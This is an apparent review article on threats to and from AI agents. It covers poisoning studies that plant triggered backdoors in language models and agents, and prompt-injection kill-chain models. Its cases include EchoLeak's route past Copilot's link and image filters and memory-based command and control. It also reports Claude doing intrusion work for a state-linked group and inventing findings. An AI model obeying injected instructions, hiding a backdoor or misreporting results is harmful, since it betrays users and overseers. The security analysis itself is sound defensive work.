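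Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights). They trained most of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size.

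The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it immediately, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can often be measured only after further training.

No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text of the 13-billion-parameter models. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to reach the old benchmark of 0.1%.

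Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger came with them. The outcome depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Similar but incorrect triggers rarely worked, so a tester who nearly guessed the right one would usually still have seen the model refuse.

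They did not establish why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. A model adjusts its weights after each batch of text, and they suspect that the attack needs a certain number of successive adjustments on batches containing poisoned examples. In a smaller set of runs, packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, which fits this explanation.

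The figure of 250 applies only to a crude behaviour in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues write that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They also planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

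### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Earlier studies had left this open. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of further training, while Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor. However, Hubinger's team planted its backdoors after the first round of training, which requires access that someone posting on the web does not have.

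Hu and colleagues tracked a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then trained the models without poisoned data, first on example conversations and tasks, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally on command-line tasks with rewards for success. They gave each finished agent about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger, with 32 attempts at each prompt. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the malicious command in at least one attempt.

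| Model size | Folder-name trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training did almost nothing to remove the folder-name backdoor. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after the example conversations, 91.3% after the comparisons and 92.7% at the end. It worked equally well on folder names that had not appeared in the poisoned documents.

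The poisoned agents also never produced the command on a standard set of harmless prompts. Before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. In work on a different question, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that damage to a model's general performance grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share, which also suggests that a tiny share would do too little damage to be easily noticed on such tests.

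Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works gives a higher success rate than a single attempt would. Hu and colleagues justify this by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for the folder name, which comes up in daily work. It is less convincing for the rare string, because the attacker has to show it to the agent each time and may be noticed.

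The number of poisoned documents is a bigger reservation. Going by the ratio the researchers report, 0.1% of this training set is about half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 2025 study, although each was much shorter. When they tried smaller amounts with the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents, but on only 0.8% with 20 times as much poison. These were single training runs, and the researchers attribute the reversal to chance. Chance seems to matter a good deal, since the comparison run at the full 0.1% reached 20.0%, nearly double the three-run average of 10.5%. A small amount of poison evidently had some effect, but nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can produce a dependable backdoor in an agent.

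The rise with model size is better supported, at least up to 4 billion parameters. All three sizes were trained on the same text and the same poison, so the larger models must have learned or kept more of the poison. This fits the 2025 finding that larger models do not need more poisoned documents. Leading models are orders of magnitude larger, and many have an intermediate training stage on high-quality data, a stage Hu and colleagues did not include.

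Both experiments also skip the hardest part of delivery, because the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to publish it where a crawler will find it, and it then has to survive the removal of duplicates and low-quality text. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that Wikipedia is not typical of such data, and that attackers could use public discussion pages to plant text across far more of the web. It also develops a method to estimate how much malicious text remains after crawling and filtering. No one has yet combined this kind of estimate with a test of the finished agent, so the number of documents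 an attacker would have to publish is still unknown.

### Poisoned weights and compromised software

Poisoning a model's weights and planting a malicious program in the software around it are both often called supply chain attacks. Natanzi and Tang put tampered weights and vulnerable software packages in the same packaging stage. *Towards Secure MLOps* goes further and treats all its attack categories as possible variations on a supply chain attack, so the term is little help in deciding what to repair.

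A scanner may recognise the harmful code in compromised software, and a company that finds it can remove the package and change any passwords the code may have stolen. Poisoned weights are only numbers, with no harmful code for a scanner to recognise, and the company has to replace or retrain the model. A digital signature shows whether someone has altered the weights since the developer signed them, but it does not reveal a backdoor that the model learned in training, because the backdoor was already there when the developer signed the file. A single file can contain both poisoned weights and harmful code, because some formats for storing models allow code to run when someone opens the file.

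The seven attack categories in *Towards Secure MLOps* are more useful than its broad definition of a supply chain. Two cover attacks on people and their accounts, through deception or stolen credentials. The other five cover attacks on pipeline infrastructure, data, models, running systems and networks. A summary table maps the categories to six phases: administrative setup, data collection, model development, approval, deployment and monitoring. It marks infrastructure attacks in every phase, which makes sense because the same servers and automated scripts support the whole process. It marks model attacks in only one phase, although according to the accompanying text they can arise in every phase from training to deployment. A team that relied on the table alone would look for altered models in too few phases.

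The survey also labels a technique a "Potential Research Gap" if it found no matching countermeasure. One such technique is the erosion of a dataset's integrity, but elsewhere the survey recommends checksums, records of where data came from and the removal of suspect examples. Some of these gaps may reflect how MITRE ATLAS pairs techniques with countermeasures rather than a real lack of defences.

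Its examples of poisoning outside the laboratory also differ greatly from a triggered backdoor. They include manipulated samples on VirusTotal, a service for sharing and checking suspicious files, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing offensive messages. The closest example is a 2023 demonstration in which someone uploaded a tampered language model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

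### The supply chain incidents of 2026

Two cases from 2026 involved real attackers, and in both the harmful part was mostly ordinary code. In February, VirusTotal found malicious "skills", or add-ons that give an agent new abilities, for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. The skills looked like legitimate automation packages but contained programs that steal passwords, install other malware or give an intruder remote access, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, which summarises a report by Google's security company Mandiant.

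The skills that VirusTotal found carried conventional malware, so supply chain categories designed for ordinary software describe them well and defenders need no new stage. Someone published a useful-looking package, users installed it, and it ran hostile code. The finding does not show how many people installed the skills. A skill could in principle do harm using only written instructions to the agent. A scanner looking for malicious programs might then find nothing, and defenders would need to record a prompt injection.

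The second case, which is better documented, involved a criminal group that Google calls UNC6780 and others call TeamPCP. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), by the security company NopalCyber, describes how the attack began. The group still had working credentials from an earlier theft because the stolen credentials had not all been replaced. On 19 March it used them to tamper with Trivy, a free security scanner that many developers run automatically when they build software. The group attached malicious code to 76 of the 77 version labels of one Trivy component, so even developers who asked for an older version could receive the code.

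From there the group reached LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to more than 100 providers of language models. SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026) describes two malicious releases that stole credentials from people who installed them. The attackers had not broken into LiteLLM's source code repository, so anyone who inspected only the code published there would have found nothing wrong. Like a training-time backdoor, this attack passed from one organisation to the next before it reached its victims, but it moved much faster and its code began stealing as soon as it ran. Malicious packages like these give people much more to discover than a dormant backdoor does. SecurityBrief Asia reports Google's observation that people often discover malicious packages quickly once they are live.

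Mandiant's investigators found that UNC6780 had stolen credentials for AI services and proprietary AI data. Security companies disagree about how far the campaign was aimed at AI. Trend Micro says it did not specifically target AI infrastructure, and that LiteLLM was valuable collateral because it holds so many access keys in one place. Google Cloud says the group targeted AI environments as a way in, and classifies the results under two risks from its own AI security framework, "Insecure Integrated Component" and "Rogue Actions". Each account could be true of a different part of the campaign, which lasted months. In either case, access keys for language models are a new target, but stealing them requires only the usual tactics of initial access, credential access and exfiltration.

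Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) supports this reading. The 9 March edition, published ten days before the Trivy attack, says the most pressing problems are rarely novel attacks specific to AI.

One part of the UNC6780 case does need an AI-specific entry. Help Net Security reports that the group used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and against security scanners that rely on language models. A defender with only the conventional categories could record the malicious package but not how its text misled the scanner. ATLAS already covers the attack on scanners under Defense Evasion. The injection is a new technique under an existing tactic, and it works on a model already running.

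## Attacks that take over a deployed agent

An agent reads email, web pages and documents as part of its work, so an attacker can try to take it over by putting instructions in something it will read. The attacker doesn't need to influence its training or install a malicious package on its computer. If the injection succeeds, the agent does what the attacker wants, using the permissions its operator gave it. At least five groups have published stage models for such attacks, which describe much the same mechanism in different words.

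### From text to action

Suppose an attacker emails an employee whose company uses the travel assistant. The email is about a conference in Lisbon, but it includes an instruction for the assistant to send the employee's recent invoices to an outside address.

1. *The text arrives.* The mail server accepts the email, which has no attachment and no malicious code. The attacker could also have used a web page, a calendar invitation or an image with words in it.
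2. *The assistant reads it.* A few days later the employee asks which trips are coming up. The application searches the mailbox and copies the matching emails into the model's context window, the text that the model takes into account when it produces its next output.
3. *The model treats part of it as an instruction.* The context window now holds the operator's instructions, the employee's question and the attacker's line, and the model may act on any of them.
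4. *The assistant calls its tools.* It searches for invoices and sends an email, using access that the company gave it for booking travel.
5. *The text stays or moves on.* The email remains in the mailbox, where the assistant may find it again. The assistant may also save the instruction in its memory, or repeat it in a message that another agent reads.

On the third step, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a Lawfare article, that a line hidden in a document has the same authority as a system command. This is slightly overstated, because developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, and crude injections often fail. But training only makes the model less likely to obey the attacker's line.

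The fourth step is hard to notice because each action looks normal. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they run, writes an action as a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts). In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer database and then tries to email customer data to an outside partner. Here t is the email tool, op is "send", p holds the address and the message, id identifies the user and the agent's account, and ts is the time. A mail server that checked these five items would find nothing wrong, since the user is allowed to write to partners and the agent is allowed to send email for the user. Only ctx, the record of the original request and the agent's actions since, shows that the message doesn't fit the task, and an ordinary mail server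 never receives that record.

An injected instruction can also lie dormant until the user triggers it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the Lawfare article, describes a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant that began with a calendar invitation. The invitation's title contained an instruction to open a Zoom link once the user typed a phrase such as "thank you". When the user asked about upcoming meetings and then thanked the assistant, it opened the link and the user was on camera. Some agents cannot change their plans while reading untrusted content. The delay gets round this restriction because the assistant acts later, in response to the user's own message. The phrase works like a backdoor trigger, except that the attacker plants it in a calendar rather than in the model's weights.

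### Persistence through memory

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* lists four places where injected text can persist: the current session's history, a user's saved memories, a database shared by several users, and the agent's own plan. The location affects who is harmed, because a false entry in one user's memory persists across that user's sessions, while a false document in a shared database can affect everyone whose questions retrieve it.

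Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence by how the injected text returns to the model. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text stays in an email or document until someone asks a question to which it seems relevant. The Lisbon email might never be retrieved again if the employee stops travelling. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in the assistant's long-term memory, which the application adds to every conversation. This guarantees that the model will read the text again, but the model may ignore the instruction in one conversation and obey it in a later one. Brodt and colleagues say this second kind guarantees reactivation, although their own comparison of attack types lists the outcome of prompt injection as non-deterministic.

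A planted memory may not look malicious. In an example from AARM, an attacker plants a note that the user likes to copy a certain address on any email with financial data, "for compliance purposes". A real user might have such a preference, so a reviewer would need to know who owns the address or where the note came from to tell that it was false.

An attacker can also use an agent's memory to send it new commands. In October 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT. A web page caused ChatGPT to save a memory with instructions to visit a public page at the start of each new conversation and follow any commands it found there. He could then change the commands without touching the victim's account again. This is traditional command and control, except that the program contacting the attacker is the victim's own assistant. It is still rare, and Brodt and colleagues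 found it in only two of the 36 studies and incidents they reviewed. In several others, the injection made an agent download ordinary malware, which then opened a conventional connection to the attacker.

### Spread between agents

An injection spreads when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The best-known demonstration is Morris II, a worm for email assistants that researchers presented in March 2024. The injected email contained a prompt that made the assistant copy the prompt, along with some of the user's private data, into the replies it drafted. A recipient's assistant did the same when it read one of these replies, so a single injection could compromise many people. However, Schneier and colleagues note that users requested the drafts and sent the infected emails themselves, and that the spread was sublinear. The worm would presumably spread faster among agents that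 send messages without waiting for a user.

A second route exploits the trust between agents and needs no copying. *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino) examines the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard from Google that lets agents delegate tasks to one another. A2A verifies which agent is making a request but not whether the request makes sense for that agent. If an attacker takes over a finance manager's assistant, the assistant can ask a payments agent for a transfer, and the payments agent receives the request from an agent it trusts. The payments agent is working properly and has read no injected text, so a search of its records for hostile instructions would find none.

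Both routes resemble lateral movement, but the attacker doesn't need to steal passwords, since the agent already has the access and the channel. Brodt and colleagues stretch the term further by applying it to the calendar attack, because Google Assistant opened Zoom, a second application. But the attacker had not compromised Zoom. The assistant opened it with a permission it already had, so this was a tool call, and only the worm moved laterally.

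### The five stage models

NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain has five stages and a loop. AARM has four stages, and the lifecycle in *Agents of Chaos* has six. Piccardo and colleagues based their four phases on the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making from military strategy. The promptware kill chain of Brodt and colleagues has seven stages; "promptware" is their term for prompts that behave like malware. The table puts similar stages in the same row, and an empty cell means the model has no stage for that event.

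| What happens | AI Kill Chain | AARM lifecycle | Six-stage lifecycle | Agentic Kill Chain | Promptware kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies the target | Recon | | | | |
| The attacker places hostile text | Poison | Injection | Insertion | Semantic infection | Initial access |
| The agent reads it | Hijack | Hijacking | Exposure and selection | Semantic infection | Initial access |
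| The model treats it as an instruction | Hijack | Hijacking | Interpretation and planning | Cognitive compromise | Privilege escalation, if the model would otherwise refuse |
| The text makes the agent explore its surroundings | | | | | Reconnaissance |
| The agent uses its tools | Hijack | Execution | Activation and action | Systemic execution | Actions on objective |
| The text lasts into later sessions | Persist | | Persistence and propagation | Spread over several phases | Persistence |
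| The attacker sends new instructions | Iterate/pivot | | | | Command and control |
| Other agents or users become victims | Iterate/pivot | | Persistence and propagation | Agency propagation | Lateral movement |
| Harm results | Impact | Impact | Activation and action | Systemic execution | Actions on objective |
| The defender responds | | | Detection, containment and recovery | | |

Poison, injection, insertion, semantic infection and initial access are five names for nearly the same stage, but the lifecycle models differ on when it ends. NVIDIA considers the poison stage complete once the attacker's text is somewhere the AI model will eventually process it. Brodt and colleagues consider initial access complete only when the text is in the context window. Piccardo and colleagues require that the text demonstrably influence the AI model's output. Before the employee asks about trips, the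 Lisbon email has therefore completed the stage only by NVIDIA's definition. Two companies using different definitions to count the attacks that got past this stage could report very different numbers for the same mailboxes.

The rows on reading and interpretation are the main addition to the older models. The Cyber Kill Chain would put both under exploitation, which made sense when opening a PDF triggered a flaw immediately. But an agent can read a malicious instruction many times before following it, or never follow it. Only *Agents of Chaos* makes exposure a separate stage, which includes the moment when an agent picks a tool from a registry or installs an add-on. This stage therefore covers the spoofed database tool in Cisco's example, where the attack succeeds because the agent chooses the wrong tool.

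In the promptware model, reconnaissance happens after the break-in, when the injected prompt gets the victim's AI model to list the files, tools and databases within reach. Brodt and colleagues contrast this with the Cyber Kill Chain, where reconnaissance comes first. The stage is less new than that contrast suggests, because ATT&CK and the Unified Kill Chain have long had a separate tactic, discovery, for looking around after a break-in. The new part is that the attacker can leave the work to the victim's model, which is useful when a poisoned web page might end up in any of several products. Only one of the 36 cases has this stage, as most attackers knew their target beforehand and wrote the prompt to suit it.

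In Brodt and colleagues' model, the privilege escalation stage is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse or its operator told it to refuse. The analogy is awkward because jailbreaking doesn't change the agent's permissions. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can skip this stage by asking for something the model would do anyway, such as summarising a file or adding a link.

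AARM has no stage for persistence or spread. It treats memory poisoning and propagation between agents as separate threats, because its lifecycle shows where its own check belongs, between hijacking and execution. It calls hijacking unobservable, since nobody can reliably read a model's reasons from outside. *Agents of Chaos* puts persistence and propagation in one stage, although a company can delete a false note from one assistant's memory in a minute but cannot recall a worm that has reached its customers. The review makes little use of the six stages. It sorts its 284 attacks into eight classes by mechanism, and records each attack's entry point and trigger as separate attributes.

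The Agentic Kill Chain suits groups of cooperating agents, for which Piccardo and colleagues designed it, better than the single assistants in most of the published demonstrations. It adapts the observe-orient-decide-act loop by merging "orient" and "decide" and adding "impact" at the end, and it assigns "act" to the spread from one agent to others. An assistant that works alone and forwards invoices therefore skips the "act" phase, even though it has acted, and goes directly from cognitive compromise to systemic execution.

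### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Aim's researchers had found it in January and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. The most detailed academic account, Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), is based on published information and does not reproduce the attack. Reddy and Gujral report no sign that anyone had used the vulnerability against real victims, so it counts as an exercise rather than an incident, although their subtitle calls it a real-world exploit.

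The attacker sends one email to an employee of the target company. It is worded like a normal business request to a person, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter lets it through. When the employee later asks Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own files, follows the email's instructions, and puts sensitive details from the files into the web address of an image in its answer. The program that displays the answer tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server. Copilot also had a safeguard that removes outside links from its answers and another that blocks images from unapproved sites. The researchers got past the first with a form of link it did not recognise, and past the second with an approved Microsoft service that would fetch the address for them. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee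 would have seen at most a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a deployed AI product. Brodt and colleagues list several earlier demonstrations, including one from August 2024 in which a malicious email made the same product, Copilot, leak login codes. EchoLeak was distinctive because the victim did not have to click anything, though they did have to use Copilot. Piccardo and colleagues write that the email triggered the leak on receipt, but in the sequence Reddy and Gujral describe, no data leaves the company until the victim asks Copilot a question.

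The table maps EchoLeak onto the stages of three models. Brodt and colleagues classified the attack under their own model, and the entries for the other two follow from those models' stage definitions.

| Event | Cyber Kill Chain | AI Kill Chain | Promptware kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers learn how Copilot's safeguards work | Reconnaissance | Recon | No stage |
| They write the email | Weaponization | Poison | Initial access |
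| The email reaches the mailbox | Delivery | Poison | Initial access |
| The email stays there for later questions | Installation, loosely | Persist | Persistence (retrieval-dependent) |
| Copilot retrieves the email and follows it | Exploitation | Hijack | Initial access, then privilege escalation |
| Copilot writes the details into an image address | Actions on objectives | Hijack | Actions on objective |
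| The display loads the image and sends the details out | Actions on objectives | Impact | Actions on objective |

In EchoLeak, everything the attacker contributes after the preparation is in one email. The email is both the weapon and the means of delivery, it persists because nobody deletes it, and its text contains the attacker's objective. The 2009 attack had several separate parts that defenders could recognise, whereas EchoLeak gives them only the email and an odd image address at the end. Installation also comes before exploitation, because the email is "installed" as soon as it arrives.

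The Cyber Kill Chain covers the months of study and preparation, which the promptware model leaves out because it starts with the injection. But the Kill Chain is much less informative about what happens inside Copilot. It uses a single stage, exploitation, for both retrieving the email and following its instructions. A defender who looked for a new program at the installation stage would find none. It also doesn't show that the employee's question triggered the attack.

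NVIDIA's model separates hijack from impact, which is the most useful division of the three for this attack. In EchoLeak, Copilot wrote the stolen details into its answer, but they left the company only when an ordinary piece of software loaded an image. NVIDIA notes that a model often can't cause harm itself, but its outputs can once other programs use them. Its worked example is close to EchoLeak, with a poisoned forum post in place of the email. NVIDIA notes that persistence there is automatic for as long as the post stays in the database.

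The promptware model handles persistence best, since it shows that each new leak would depend on a question that made Copilot retrieve the email. It is weak on privilege escalation, which Brodt and colleagues define as jailbreaking. For EchoLeak, they count Copilot's automatic mixing of outside email with internal files as this stage. That mixing is a serious design fault, but it isn't jailbreaking. If it weren't counted, EchoLeak would cross three stages instead of four. Such decisions affect their main finding, the number of attacks that cross four or more stages. They give that number as at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, while their summary table adds up to 22.

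None of the three has a stage for getting past safeguards, which took most of the effort in EchoLeak. Brodt and colleagues say they treat evasion as part of every stage. ATLAS has a tactic for evasion, but MITRE limits it to security software that uses AI. The prompt injection filter would probably qualify, but the link filter and the rule about images would not.

AARM fits this case even less well, because in its third stage the agent calls tools with parameters the attacker controls. Copilot could not send email by itself, and the data leaked through the display. Software that checked only Copilot's tool calls would have recorded a search for documents to answer a question.

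### Whether agents need their own models

Piccardo and colleagues argue that the older models fail because attacks on agents target the agent's reasoning rather than the computers it runs on. Two features of the attacks above support this argument. First, the attack persists as a meaning, such as "copy this address on financial emails", which has the same effect in any wording and may survive when the agent summarises its notes. Second, the harm comes from functions that work as designed. Copilot searched the files it was supposed to search, and nobody had broken into an account.

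The second feature is a long-standing security problem. AARM cites the confused deputy problem, which researchers described in 1988, where someone without privileges tricks a privileged program into misusing its privileges. Suppose a print service can read every file on a company's network. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll asks the service to print it, and the service does so because it checks its own permissions instead of the employee's. This requires no malfunction or stolen password. Copilot was in the same position when an outsider's email caused it to read internal files.

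The rest of EchoLeak also has precedents. Reddy and Gujral match each step to a standard list of web application risks that long predates AI assistants. They class the hidden instructions as injection and Copilot's use of an outsider's email in internal work as broken access control. They class the detour through an approved Microsoft service as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to fetch an address for them. They also match every step to existing US government security controls, such as least privilege and limits on where information may flow. Persistence in stored content is familiar too, since a malicious script in a web page's comments runs again for each visitor. Brodt and colleagues find that prompt injection shares important features with script injection.

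This reply explains the problem better than it explains how to fix it. The designers of the print service can fix it by passing along the employee's identity with each request and checking that identity instead of the service's own. There is no equally clean fix for an agent, because its request to open a file depends on everything in its context window. The email and the employee's question both contributed, and nothing in the request records how much. Designers can restore the old boundary by keeping outside text and sensitive files separate, but then the assistant can't do some of the tasks people bought it for, such as comparing a supplier's email with the company's own contract.

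A browser can block every script in a comment because comments don't need scripts. The same defense doesn't work for an assistant's memory, which is meant to influence what the assistant does, so the assistant can't ignore every stored sentence that might influence it.

The best argument for new models is thus narrower than the one Piccardo and colleagues make. Defenders need to record when the agent read a text, whether it acted on it, and whose text it was, which the Cyber Kill Chain does not include. They could add these to an existing model, much as MITRE added AI-specific techniques to the tactics that ATLAS took from ATT&CK.

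Piccardo and colleagues test their framework on a scenario they call the Poisoned Concierge. An email about a conference trip contains instructions hidden in labels meant for screen readers. A personal AI travel agent reads them and adopts a new goal, to access a "verification wallet". It passes the request in fragments through a second agent that handles logistics, which leads to an irreversible cryptocurrency payment. Piccardo and colleagues conclude that threat models based on network break-ins cannot capture this chain, but they composed the scenario themselves, from attacks in the literature and another paper's design for a travel service, and its phases match those of their framework. The older models also cover much of the chain. The email is delivery, the messages between agents resemble lateral movement, and the payment is actions on objectives. Those models have no good term for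 the moment when the travel agent adopts the new goal, and an investigator with only the usual logs would have trouble seeing that moment whichever model they used.

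## Intrusions an AI system carries out for a human attacker

An attacker who uses AI as a tool can attack a victim that has no AI. An agent could break into a 2009 office network with the same phishing and stolen passwords that people used then, so the older models ought to describe most of what happens. But software now carries out stages that used to need a skilled person. This casts doubt on the Cyber Kill Chain's assumptions that intruders reuse old attack tools because new ones are expensive, and that a person operates the command channel.

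### Where AI would save an attacker the most

Developers often test a model's hacking ability with puzzles in which it has to find hidden text on a computer. A high score shows that the model has a skill, but not which attacks that skill would make easier. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes looking at the cost of attacks instead. It compares this method to measuring inflation, with a basket of typical attacks in place of a basket of groceries.

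1. *Choose the attacks.* The team studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with records of real breaches. The attempts included researching published software flaws, writing fraudulent business emails and picking out sensitive files from a large collection. The team then chose seven kinds of attack, such as phishing, malware and denial of service, that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.
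2. *Find the bottlenecks.* These are the stages that cost an attacker the most time, money or skill.
3. *Test the skills those stages need.* The team used 50 unpublished challenges from a company called Pattern Labs.
4. *Estimate the savings.* The results should show how much cheaper a model makes each stage.

For the second step, ten security experts at Google estimated how much it would cost a colleague of median skill to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. The team counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

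| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

By these averages, halving the cost of weaponization would cut the cost of an attack by about 18%, while making installation free would cut it by only 3%. If weaponization became free, reconnaissance would account for about 30% of the remaining cost and would be the next stage to watch.

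The figures are rough because only one or two experts made the first estimate for each attack, and one attack can dominate an average. For example, actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it. The team also chose attacks of exceptional impact, which most criminals would never attempt.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges. They concluded that current AI mainly added speed and scale. That test result is now out of date. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could both complete multi-step simulated network intrusions without human help. The cost estimates are less dated because they describe attacks made without AI. The fourth step is the least developed. The team reports success rates and a chart of potential savings, but a success rate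 on challenges does not measure the days or dollars an attacker would save.

### What attackers asked Claude to do

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since published a record of how attackers used its products. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers selected those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. They summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK version 18, the current version at the time. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics in that version.

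Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds components for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. If someone used Claude to write working malware and Anthropic found no victim, multiplication would give a score of zero, but addition would still count the malware. The score ranks how much concern a case deserves, but it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

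Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare their attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. This fits the DeepMind survey, in which weaponization was the most expensive stage. But the confirmation is weak because 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which attracts people who want code.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter article on the same data, presents a shift towards the later stages of attacks as a main conclusion. Guru and colleagues are more cautious in the full report, where they call the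 shift subtle, add that the most common techniques hardly changed, and concede that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores.

They also found that counting techniques is a poor way to judge an attacker. The least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it explains about 7% of the variation in that score. Security teams used to take a wide range of techniques as a sign of a well-funded group, but a model can now help a beginner with all of them.

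That explanation is plausible, but the study has no comparison group from before attackers had AI, so it cannot show that technique counts worked better in the past. It also counts only what people did with Claude. A skilled intruder who already knows how to move through a network may never ask Claude for help with it, which would make skilled intruders look more like unskilled ones in the data.

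Lateral movement was a better marker of risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring method may partly explain this difference, since Guru and colleagues gave lateral movement one of the highest risk weights.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's highest-risk case was GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the group in September 2025 and made the campaign public in November. The group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations at once and broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It connected Claude to open-source security testing tools so Claude could run commands as well as suggest them. Claude then carried out reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration, choosing its next steps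 and which data to collect.

ATT&CK easily passes the first part of this test, since Guru and colleagues could describe the campaign with 30 existing techniques under 13 of the 14 tactics. But dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar technique profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. An analyst who saw only the list of techniques would have had no reason to pick out the only group that Anthropic gave the maximum score of 100.

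It is less clear how autonomous the campaign was. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but that figure doesn't measure AI's share of the decisions. If agents take a thousand small actions and a person approves the three that matter most, more than 99% of the operation is automated, but it could still be described as under close human control.

Anthropic's descriptions are consistent with both readings. Guru and colleagues write that attackers' software lets models execute large parts of an attack "without human intervention", while the shorter article says that GTG-1002 needed human input "at a few key moments". People also built the software that let Claude link the stages. Anthropic wrote in its original report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Someone therefore had to check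 the results, which makes it hard to call the operation autonomous.

### What ATT&CK does not record

Guru and colleagues name several AI behaviours that had no entry in version 18 of ATT&CK: running the stages of an attack in sequence, deciding in real time where to go next, selecting targets, and acting without human intervention. They want MITRE to add categories for these behaviours that would span the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

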